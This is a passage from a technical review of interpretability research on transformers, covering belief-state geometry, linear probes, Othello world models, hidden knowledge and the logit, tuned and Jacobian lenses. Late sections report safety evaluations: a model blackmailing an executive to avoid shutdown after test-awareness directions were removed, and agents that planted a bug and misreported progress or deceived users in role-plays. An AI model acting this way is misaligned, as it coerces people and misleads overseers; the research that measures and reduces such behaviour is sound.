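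They ran five sources in parallel and merged their outputs, so that each combination of five sub-tokens became one token. Three sources were versions of Mess3, with three possible sub-tokens each, and the other two were Bloch Walks, with four each. According to Simplex, the research group behind much of this work, a hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to generate a Bloch Walk, while a one-qubit quantum system can generate one. The belief is then still a short vector that follows the same update rule, but it is no longer a list of probabilities. Shai and colleagues call the general version a predictive vector.

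Each token combined one symbol from each of five sources, giving 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, or 433 tokens with the start marker. The transformer received only arbitrary token numbers, which did not show that a token had five parts. Each source has a three-dimensional predictive vector with one constraint, so it varies in two dimensions. A joint belief about all five sources would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. When the sources are independent, multiplying the separate beliefs gives the joint belief, so no information is lost.

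The trained models used close to the smaller number of dimensions. Capturing 95% of the variance of the residual stream took about 100 dimensions before training and 11 afterwards, whereas the joint representation would need 135. A model of width 480, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave a similar result. Linear maps recovered all five predictive vectors. When only one source varied at a time, the dimensions needed for the five sources added up to 14, and the five sets of vectors together spanned 12, so the subspaces barely overlapped. Factoring also appeared in a chain where each source depended on the ones before it, if the observed tokens made the beliefs separable.

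Part of this result follows from the output layer. For independent sources, the probability of a token is a product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, one per source. Three of the sources have two free log-ratios each and the other two have three each, which makes 12 dimensions in total. Because the logits are linear in h, the part of h that affects them must also be a sum of five parts in at most 12 dimensions in any exact predictor. The softmax does not require these parts to be orthogonal or the model's spare dimensions to be nearly empty. It also doesn't explain why the token vectors already have about 12 significant dimensions before the first layer.

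These experiments also do not test for beliefs beyond the next token, because each source's predictive vector corresponds one to one with the probabilities of its next sub-token, as it does for Mess3 on its own.

#### When the parts are not independent

Shai and colleagues tested whether models factor their beliefs, keeping a separate one for each source, even when this makes their predictions less accurate. They replaced each token with a random one with probability ε. A token that is very unlikely for one source is then probably noise, so it should also count for less as evidence about the other four. Separate beliefs cannot represent this dependence between the sources.

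At every ε tested, the representation first collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. It stayed near 10 at ε = 0.2, but at higher noise levels it expanded later in training as the models learned what the separate beliefs did not capture.

Shai and colleagues call this an inductive bias towards factoring, a preference that comes from the network and its training rather than from the data. The early collapse supports this interpretation, since the noisy source's exact log-probabilities are no longer a sum over the sources. But the dimension count ignores the last 5% of the variance, and low-variance directions can still matter for predictions, so a model that looks factored at ε = 0.2 may hold some of the joint information. Recurrent networks were also closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, though the variance spread over more dimensions in wider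 networks.

### From toy sources to language

The 2024 experiments used sources with three to five states and vocabularies of two or three tokens. The idea is hard to apply to language because any sequence data can be generated by some hidden Markov model, possibly with infinitely many states, so language has belief states by definition. A meaningful test would have to check whether a model represents beliefs about particular variables, but for ordinary text nobody can compute the correct beliefs to compare with the model's.

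Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoids this problem by planting the latent variable in the training text. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, at every token, along one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden Markov chain arranged in a ring determined the active direction, moving to a neighbouring one about once in 20 tokens. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer from scratch on the text alone. Because the steering is known, one can calculate an ideal observer's belief about the active direction.

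A linear probe on the new model recovered that belief with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the recovery required no knowledge of the ring. The remaining 0.08 reflects how the direction moves. As belief updating predicts, this difference disappeared before the first switch, where knowing the ring gives no advantage.

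Jerpelea also separates the geometry of beliefs from the geometry of concepts, meaning the arrangement of the average hidden states for the eight directions. Hidden states just after a switch still carried traces of the neighbouring direction, which at first made these averages appear to form a ring. With only the text before the first switch, the ring was no longer visible in a plot of the two main axes of variation. A fitted circle still explained 38% of the variance at one layer, more for the true order than for any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control models, the true order was unremarkable. The loop of weekdays that Wurgaft and colleagues found might similarly come from the way days follow one another in text.

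Pretrained models can also infer a source from the prompt. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions approximated that distribution, and its hidden states lay on smooth curves indexed by the mean and the spread. When the distribution's mean jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predicted spread first widened and took about 300 more numbers to recover.

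The curves are a problem for simple linear accounts. Probes could tell nine values of the mean apart with up to 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on two neighbouring values worked poorly on distant ones. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 to 700 made the distribution far too wide around the midpoint, while following the curve largely preserved the width. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that a globally linear representation is often inadequate. But curvature does not by itself contradict a linear code for beliefs. If each possible mean is a separate corner, as the source states are in Mess3, the point halfway between 300 and 700 represents an equal chance of either mean. The resulting distribution has a standard deviation of about 224 instead of 100, so such a code would also produce excess width.

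There is little evidence for real language. *Stories in Space* (2026) treats a model's belief at each point in a story as a distribution over six emotions, but a story has no transition matrix from which to calculate the correct distribution. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts without deciding in advance what they should represent. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Levinson grouped related directions and kept 13 groups whose activity fitted such a shape.

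Several unrelated features can cover different parts of a triangle without representing a mixture, so a good fit is not enough. If the position within the shape is a belief, it should predict the next token better than any single feature in the group does. Five of the 13 groups passed this test on at least one of two sets of contexts, and none of the three random groups did. The steering results were less conclusive, because one random group scored higher than all but one of the real groups.

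The exception is a group that seems to track grammatical person. It also passed the prediction test near the corners, where the model would be nearly certain, but failed in the interior, where a belief should be a mixture and a single feature should do worst. Levinson calls the findings preliminary and notes that confirming them would take labelled text that does not yet exist.

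## Probes on trained models: information that is present and information that is used

Nobody can calculate the correct belief state for a page of ordinary text, but people can label simpler properties, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a statement is true. These labels are enough to train a probe, but it is harder to work out what the probe's success means.

### What a probe's score proves

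To train a linear probe for a yes-or-no property, researchers run the model on labelled texts and record the hidden state h at one layer and position. They leave the model's weights alone and fit a vector β and a number b so that the formula

P(yes | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β·h + b)))

gives the correct labels as much probability as possible. They then test the probe on new texts. The usual scores are accuracy and AUROC, the chance that a random "yes" example gets a higher score than a random "no" example (0.5 for guessing).

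A high score shows that a probe of this kind can extract the property from h, for texts like those in the test. It doesn't show that later layers use the property, or that β tracks the property rather than something that usually accompanies it. We also learn little from it about the total amount of information in h, because the text always contains at least as much. The network's computation can, however, change how easy the information is to extract.

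A flexible enough probe can fit almost any labelling, and even a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can fit every yes-or-no labelling of 4,097 points in general position. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called the control task, which gives each word a random label and trains the same probe to predict it. A probe can only predict random labels by memorising words, so they subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real property. They found that the difference was usually larger for linear probes than for bigger neural ones. The control task guards against probes that learn the property themselves instead of reading it from the representation, but it doesn't test whether the model uses the information.

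Other researchers include the difficulty of extraction in the measure. Voita and Titov (2020) count the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, using a probe that learns from the labels sent so far. A property that is easy to extract takes few examples to learn, so its message is short. Xu and colleagues (2020) define usable information as H(z) − H(z|h), where the two terms are the lowest losses that an allowed family of probes can reach in predicting the label z without and with the hidden state h. Both measures come slightly closer to measuring use, because later layers also read the residual stream through linear maps, so information that a linear probe extracts easily is at least available to them.

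Removal tests directly check whether a network uses a property. In amnesic probing (Elazar et al., 2021), researchers scale β to a unit vector u and replace h with h − (h·u)u, which deletes everything along that direction. They fit a new probe to what is left and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. Then they run the rest of the network and compare its predictions with those it makes after the same number of random directions are removed. In the language model BERT, a probe's accuracy on a grammatical property was a poor guide to how much removing that property hurt word prediction. Removal results can also be ambiguous, because the procedure deletes whatever correlates with the property and leaves any nonlinear trace of it behind.

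None of these tests fully solves the problem of correlated cues. A direct approach is to compare the probe with classifiers that see only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) does this for probes that predict what kind of capability a user's query calls for, with 220 queries whose wording points to the wrong answer. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 12 to 23 percentage points more accurate than a classifier that counts words. (Lenses avoid the need for labels altogether, because they use the vocabulary as their set of categories.)

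### The Othello experiments

The best-known evidence that a network uses the information found by probes comes from Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and every move must trap and flip at least one opposing disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token represented a square, and the training data included neither a board nor the rules. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

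Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear (two layers) | 25.4% | 1.7% |

A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that information is missing, since a linear probe may succeed when the same information is labelled differently. *Emergent World Representations: Exploring a Sequence Model Trained on a Synthetic Task* (2022) found that nonlinear probes recovered disc colours from a network trained on Othello moves much better than linear probes did, and concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that linear probes work when the categories are "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint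 of the player at each step. Let m be 1 for a disc of that player and −1 for an opposing disc, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The colour of the disc (1 for black, −1 for white) is then the product m·t. No linear function of m and t equals this product, so the nonlinear probe had to do the multiplication itself.

To test whether the network uses the board information, Li and colleagues edited the hidden state h. They kept the probe fixed and ran gradient descent on h until the probe's output was a board with one square changed. They repeated the edit at each of the following layers, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions and counted the mistakes.

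After the edits, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes across 1,000 positions that can occur in play, compared with 2.68 for the unedited predictions. Across 1,000 positions that no legal game can reach, they averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. No training game contained those unreachable boards, so the network must have computed the moves from something very like the decoded board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that edits along the linear "mine" and "yours" directions have the same effect. The finding that networks represent the board also seems robust across architectures. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) used an unsupervised method to recover the board from seven language models with up to 99% accuracy.

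#### Boards that share their legal moves

The edits could show an effect only for squares that change which moves are legal. The evidence that networks represent other squares is weaker. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, fine-tuned networks trained on Othello moves to output the whole board. When the predicted board was wrong, it often still had the same legal moves as the true board.

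In another test, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned each network on a small sample, and looked at how it labeled new games. The networks treated different boards more alike when the boards had the same legal moves. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating games that lead to the same board alike, and a transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71.

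Fine-tuning changes the weights, so these tests measure how readily a network learns to use the board for a new task, not exactly what its hidden states contain. Still, probing gives consistent results. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that linear probes decode squares more accurately when those squares affect the next legal moves, and traced the difference to the gradients that produce each kind of feature.

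Chess gives a less favourable result. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and played against them, trying to provoke illegal moves. One opponent always chose the legal move that made a board probe most wrong. Against all 12 networks trained on random games, it did worse than an opponent that moved at random, although it should have been effective if the decoded board controlled the network's predictions. Against the network trained on ten million random games with the ordinary next-token objective, it succeeded in 54% of games, compared with 67% for random moves and 97% for an opponent that chose the move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

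Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their networks. But they probed only the last layer, where the network may already have finished using the board. Li and colleagues began their most successful edits in the middle of the network.

### When hidden states do better than outputs

A probe might give better answers than the model does if some decodable information has little effect on the output. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call this hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a question as the share of all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal states gives a larger share than every score computed from its output probabilities.

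They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the true answer if it was missing. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the question and a candidate answer, trained on separate questions. They compared it with three output scores:

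- the probability of the answer's text
- the same probability adjusted for length
- the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct

The probe outperformed the best output score for every model and every type of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones. In 7.2% of questions, the model never sampled a correct answer and gave the true one a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one.

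The practical gain was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had always included the true answer.

Several other experiments also found information in hidden states that the models' answers did not reflect. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The first was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second was often more than 90% accurate, so the same hidden states carried information about both the correct option and the model's choice. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) used a few dozen labelled examples to fit linear models to the hidden states of language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The linear models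 often estimated economic statistics better than the language models' text answers did.

The comparison somewhat favours probes, because they learn from labelled answers and output scores usually don't. The result also depends heavily on the choice of output score. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference between hidden states after right and wrong answers to 50 questions, and scored new answers by the inner product of their hidden states with that average. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, this beat the average log-probability of each answer's tokens by 10 to 32 points in five models. But average log-probability is a weak baseline. It was right only 35% to 48% of the time, and it gives correct answers lower scores when their wording is unusual.

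Armstrong and colleagues found no improvement when they used the same method to choose among a model's own free-form answers to trivia questions (35.3% correct with it, 36.0% without). They have also issued the paper under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which is closer to what studies with stronger baselines find. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined many output signals before adding the hidden state. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a probe for correctness with simple features of the prompt, such as the question's subject and difficulty.

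| Work | What the hidden state has to beat | Gain from the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Average log-probability of the answer | 10 to 32 points of accuracy |
| Gekhman and colleagues | Best of three output scores | 40% more knowledge, on average |
| *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* | Combined output signals | 0.002 to 0.060 of AUROC |
| *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* | Best set of prompt features | −2.5 to 3.0 points of accuracy |

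The tasks and units differ, so the rows allow only a rough comparison. Hidden states seem to contain information beyond what the outputs provide, since the gains in the third row are all statistically significant. How much more they contain depends largely on how hard researchers try to get the same information from the outputs.

### Why the output formula allows a gap

Under the softmax formula, the final hidden state determines the next-token distribution, but a probe and the output score usually read different states. The probability of "Volvo Buses" comes from the states just before each of its tokens, while Gekhman and colleagues' probe reads the state after the last one. The model uses that later state to predict whatever follows the answer, which may be only a full stop. A model can therefore fail to produce an answer but still represent it as correct once someone else supplies it.

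Even within a single state, a probe can read information that the output layer barely uses. The toy model's third coordinate was an extreme case, because every unembedding vector was zero there. Suppose instead that the coordinate is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false, and that only w_A is nonzero there, with a value of 0.01. A probe can read the coordinate perfectly because it can multiply it by any number. The output layer multiplies it by 0.01, so switching from false to true changes the probability of A by about a quarter of a percentage point.

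*LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions*, a short post on Llama-3.2-1B, describes a linear map from the hidden state at one token to the logit the model had given that token one step earlier. The fit had an R² above 0.6 throughout the second half of the network, except in the last layer. The hidden states therefore contain information about how strongly the model had predicted the current token. This could be a problem for research on hidden knowledge, because a probe trained to recognise correct answers might mostly be detecting how much probability the model gave them.

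### The answer-basin hypothesis

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, turn this possibility into a general claim about probes and steering vectors for correctness, safety and social bias. Many different continuations can give the same answer to a question, as when two derivations reach the same number. Yu and colleagues call the set of all such continuations the answer's basin, and their total probability m(a) its mass. The hypothesis has two parts:

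- Before the model answers, a linear direction in its hidden state tracks how concentrated the masses are, as measured by C = Σ m(a)². Masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give C = 0.54, and three equal masses give 0.33.
- After an answer, another direction tracks that answer's mass relative to its rivals.

On this account, a "correctness" probe succeeds because correct answers usually have more mass. The concept-based reading is that the direction represents correctness itself.

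To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained correctness probes on two kinds of question. In the aligned set, the model gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong one, and in the conflict set it gave it less. Both sets were labeled correctly, so a direction for correctness should be the same whichever set the probe is trained on. But on new questions, the aligned probes chose the correct answer more often than picking the answer with the higher average log-probability did, and the conflict probes chose it less often than that baseline. This happened in all 12 combinations of four models (from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families) and three datasets.

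They also trained probes using only pairs of wrong answers and the order of their masses. The table gives the share of ARC-Challenge questions on which each method ranked the correct answer first.

| Model | Average log-probability | Probe trained on pairs with large mass gaps | Probe trained on wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
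| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

For these questions, Yu and colleagues measured mass by listing the options and recording the model's preference among their letters. The probes were therefore learning to predict one of the model's outputs, and they beat another by up to 29 points. This may explain some of the large gap that Armstrong and colleagues found on the same questions, since information missing from the average log-probability might have appeared in the model's answer if it had been asked to pick a letter.

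Steering also followed probability mass. Yu and colleagues took questions where the correct answer had more mass, averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and wrong answers, and added at most a tenth of this average to Gemma-3-4B's hidden states. On new questions, whichever answer started with more mass gained more log-probability. If this holds generally, dual steering would not help, because it changes a probe's score with few side effects but cannot make the probe measure the intended property. The experiment covered only one model, two datasets and these small additions.

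These results are stronger evidence against a direction for correctness as a person would judge it than against a direction for what the model represents as true. A model that represents a false statement as true will usually also give it more probability, so the second kind of direction would also reverse on the conflict set. Even the results from probes trained on wrong answers are consistent with such a direction, if the model represents some wrong answers as more plausible than others. Prompts that tell a model to answer falsely could help distinguish represented truth from probability, because they shift probability towards answers that the model would otherwise be unlikely to give.

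Mass does not fully explain the probes' results, either. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, Yu and colleagues had a small Qwen model reason step by step and trained probes on its sampled solutions. The aligned probe chose a correct solution for 78.7% of new questions, and the conflict probe did so for 70.7%. Because this model is right so often, a probe that had only learned to prefer low-mass answers would have done far worse. In Gemma-3-4B, the conflict probe beat the output baseline on these problems.

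Gekhman and colleagues' extreme cases, in which the probe ranked first an answer that the model almost never gave, are also hard to explain if mass means the probability of producing an answer. They are easier to explain if mass means how strongly the model favors an answer among options shown in the prompt, as in Yu and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. Nobody has yet measured both kinds of mass on the same questions and checked which one the probe's rankings match more closely.

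## Reading intermediate layers as words: the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses

A lens turns the state h_ℓ at an intermediate layer ℓ into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which gives a ranked list of words. Unlike a probe, it needs no labels. The three main lenses differ in what they do to h_ℓ before passing it to the output layer.

| Lens | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | softmax(W norm(h_ℓ)) | Layer ℓ already uses the final layer's coordinates |
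| Tuned lens | softmax(W norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)) | The best guess at the final output reveals what h_ℓ contains |
| Jacobian lens | softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)) | The average effect of small changes at layer ℓ reveals what h_ℓ contains |

Here norm is the model's final normalisation, and each layer has its own A_ℓ, b_ℓ and J_ℓ.

Suppose a middle layer of the toy model holds the state (0, 1), and the later layers swap the two coordinates. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives A, B and C scores of 0, 1 and 0, so it ranks B first. The model itself swaps the coordinates before applying W, which gives scores of 2, 0 and −1, so its top token is A. The swap matrix is the Jacobian of the later layers, so the Jacobian lens also ranks A first. In a real network the later layers are nonlinear, and their Jacobian changes from one text to the next.

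The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist, is equivalent to skipping all the remaining layers. This works near the output because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but it often produces gibberish in earlier layers. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens, which learns A_ℓ and b_ℓ by minimising the KL divergence from the model's final distribution. This makes it good at predicting the output but poor at showing how the model reaches it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) compared the lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from a little over a third of the way through the network, while the other two lenses ranked "Mars" first at some later layers. In the early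 layers, A_ℓ was practically the identity matrix, and the tuned lens's advantage there came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

### Computing the Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. They compute it in four steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like its pretraining data, and store the hidden states.
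2. Choose one coordinate of the final state, add up its values at all positions, and propagate the derivative of that sum back through the network. A state can affect only its own position and later ones, so the derivative at position t combines its effects on the present and on the rest of the sequence.
3. Repeat this for all D coordinates, which gives a D × D matrix for every layer and position.
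4. Average the matrices over positions and then over prompts, leaving one matrix per layer.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = E[∂h_{L,t′} / ∂h_{ℓ,t}]

where L is the final layer and the average runs over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs of positions, and t′ equals t in only 128 of them. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped one block before the end, because the last block sometimes added noise. Ten prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate concepts.

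The Jacobian for one prompt combines a concept's general tendency to lead to a word with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to keep the general tendency and cancel the prompt-specific effects.

Each token y has a lens vector at layer ℓ, v_y = J_ℓᵀw_y, and its score before normalisation is v_y·h_ℓ. The average of many gradients is the gradient of the average, so v_y is also the direction in which a small step raises the token's average score fastest, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out. "Fastest" assumes that the step is measured by Euclidean length. A lens vector transforms like a probe under a change of coordinates, so adding one to a hidden state is open to the same objection that Park and colleagues raised against adding a probe.

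*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, applies the logit and Jacobian lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21, a word for the animal ranks first at layers 22 to 24, and body parts such as "legs" and "claws" follow at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

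#### The J-space

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the lens vectors can usually combine to produce any hidden state. To single out a smaller set of states, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as all the points that a few lens vectors, typically at most 25, can produce when combined without negative weights. The J-space is a union of many thin cones, not a subspace. They use an algorithm to find the combination closest to a given hidden state and treat the remainder as lying outside the J-space.

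The number of vectors was set at 25 because, for the median hidden state in the middle layers, after about 25 vectors the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The chosen vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance in the hidden states than random directions did, so the lens doesn't capture most of what a hidden state contains.

The lens also works only in part of the network. It produces lists of recognisable concepts from about 38% to 92% of the way between the first layer and the last. Before that the lists are mostly noise, and afterwards they show the next token.

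The noise could mean that the early layers hold nothing a word could name, or that the lens fails so far from the output. An experiment that measured the boundary without the lens suggests that it is real. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and placed the blend in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the hidden state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one or the other and switched abruptly between them. This shows that the representation changes at that depth, though the early layers could still hold concepts in a form that the average Jacobian misses.

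### Swapping and removing lens directions

A list of plausible words does not show that the model uses them. Gurnee and colleagues' main test of this is to swap two concepts inside the network. They find the combination of two lens vectors, such as those for "spider" and "ant", that comes closest to the hidden state, then swap the two coefficients and leave the rest of the state unchanged. Sonnet 4.5 normally completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, but answers 6 after the swap.

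Across 50 factual prompts with one unstated step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps can also change a model's plan for upcoming text. After "The soldier marched into the night", the model was about to end the next line with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" made it write "morning light", which changed the word before the rhyme as well.

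The researchers swapped either the vector for the intermediate concept ("France") or the vector for the answer ("Paris") at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network, so the two vectors have different roles, and the "France" vector does not work only because it resembles the "Paris" vector. This separation may not hold everywhere, since in an independent replication on Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts.

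The researchers also asked whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the hidden state. They averaged hidden states to get a vector for each concept without using the lens, then split that vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had most of the effect, even though it held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance in a task where the model chooses an item and names it, and 10% to 15% in the two-step questions.

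| What the researchers swapped | Naming task: new item among top five outputs | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens' lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The method itself produces some of this contrast. Lens vectors are by definition directions to which the outputs respond, and in the naming task the researchers made every change the same size, so changes inside the J-space had an advantage. But the definition does not guarantee that the model will compute the right number of legs from the new concept. The last row suggests that the part outside the J-space works mainly by causing later layers to write the concept into the J-space.

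The same swap, replacing France with China, changed the answers to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling their strength raised the number of successes to 101. Most failures occurred when the original concept had been weak in the lens before the swap, and swaps of number words worked poorly.

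Other uses of the same information don't depend on the J-space. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model processed a Spanish passage, the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to output, had a similarly selective effect. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Sentiment classification, grammar judgements and multiple-choice questions were nearly unaffected, while performance on translation, summarising and analogies fell sharply. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

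In a safety test, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 after the researchers removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The removal also reduced the share of runs in which its written reasoning called the situation a test, from 71% to 3%. This makes the increase in blackmail harder to interpret, because keeping those words out of the written reasoning could itself have changed the decision.

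### Training on reflections that the model never writes

If a model reasons with representations of words it might produce, then changing what it would write when interrupted should also change what it does uninterrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They let the model work on ten thousand tasks, interrupted each at a random turn and asked a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection in response, with twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution in its context. The researchers then removed the principles and fine-tuned the model to produce the same reflection, calculating the loss only on the reflection.

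One evaluation used 27 transcripts in which a software agent had failed to find a bug and planted one instead, and the model had to write a progress report. The other used 100 role-plays with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. Neither included a request for a reflection. A language model graded the responses from 0 (honest) to 1 (dishonest). The researchers also removed the lens vectors of words related to ethics and reflection that had become more active after training.

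| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reports | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Role-plays | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Training greatly improved both scores, although the training data contained no honest reports or refusals in role-play. Removing the word vectors undid most of the gain on the first test and about half on the second, so the improvement depends at least partly on those directions. The result is weaker evidence that the interruption format matters, since any training that made the model more honest might work through the same directions.

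### What an average of Jacobians measures

It is surprising that the Jacobian lens works. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes around one state, but Gurnee and colleagues average thousands of Jacobians from different states and multiply the result by an entire hidden state. Two groups have proposed explanations.

#### The least-squares account

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret J_ℓ as the best linear prediction of future final states. Let f(h) be the average final state at the present and later positions, given the state h at layer ℓ. The linear map that predicts f(h) with the smallest squared error, apart from a constant, is

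B = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

A result called Stein's lemma connects this to derivatives. If p is the probability density of the hidden states, integration by parts gives

E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ], where s(h) = ∇ log p(h)

For a Gaussian with mean μ, s(h) is −Cov(h)⁻¹(h − μ). Substituting this into the right-hand side gives B, so the average Jacobian and the least-squares map are the same.

With other distributions they can be very different. In one dimension, with f(h) = h³, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3 if h follows a standard normal distribution. If h is always close to 1 or −1, the average slope is still about 3, but the least-squares slope is about 1.

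Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that hidden states in transformers are far from Gaussian, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues allow for this by deriving a formula for the error, which they report shrinks towards the output in Qwen3-8B. The larger error in early layers could explain why the lens fails there, but it also makes the account least reliable where the lens differs most from the simpler logit lens.

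Even if the states were Gaussian, a regression on one state would still differ from the network's Jacobian, which holds the states at other positions fixed. The regression lets them vary, so it also picks up anything elsewhere in the text that tends to accompany that state. This may partly explain why the tuned lens, which is also fitted to correlations, produces the answer early when the Jacobian lens does not.

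Yan and colleagues' measurements are useful even if the account is wrong. They calculated the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of pairs made up most of the total. The largest values occurred where the two positions were the same or close together, and at a few positions that influenced, or were influenced by, many others. When they rebuilt the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs, an expected intermediate concept ranked in the top ten at an average of 22.1 layer-position combinations per prompt across six tasks, up from 18.7 with all pairs. With only the largest 1%, the average was 16.5.

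#### The coherence account

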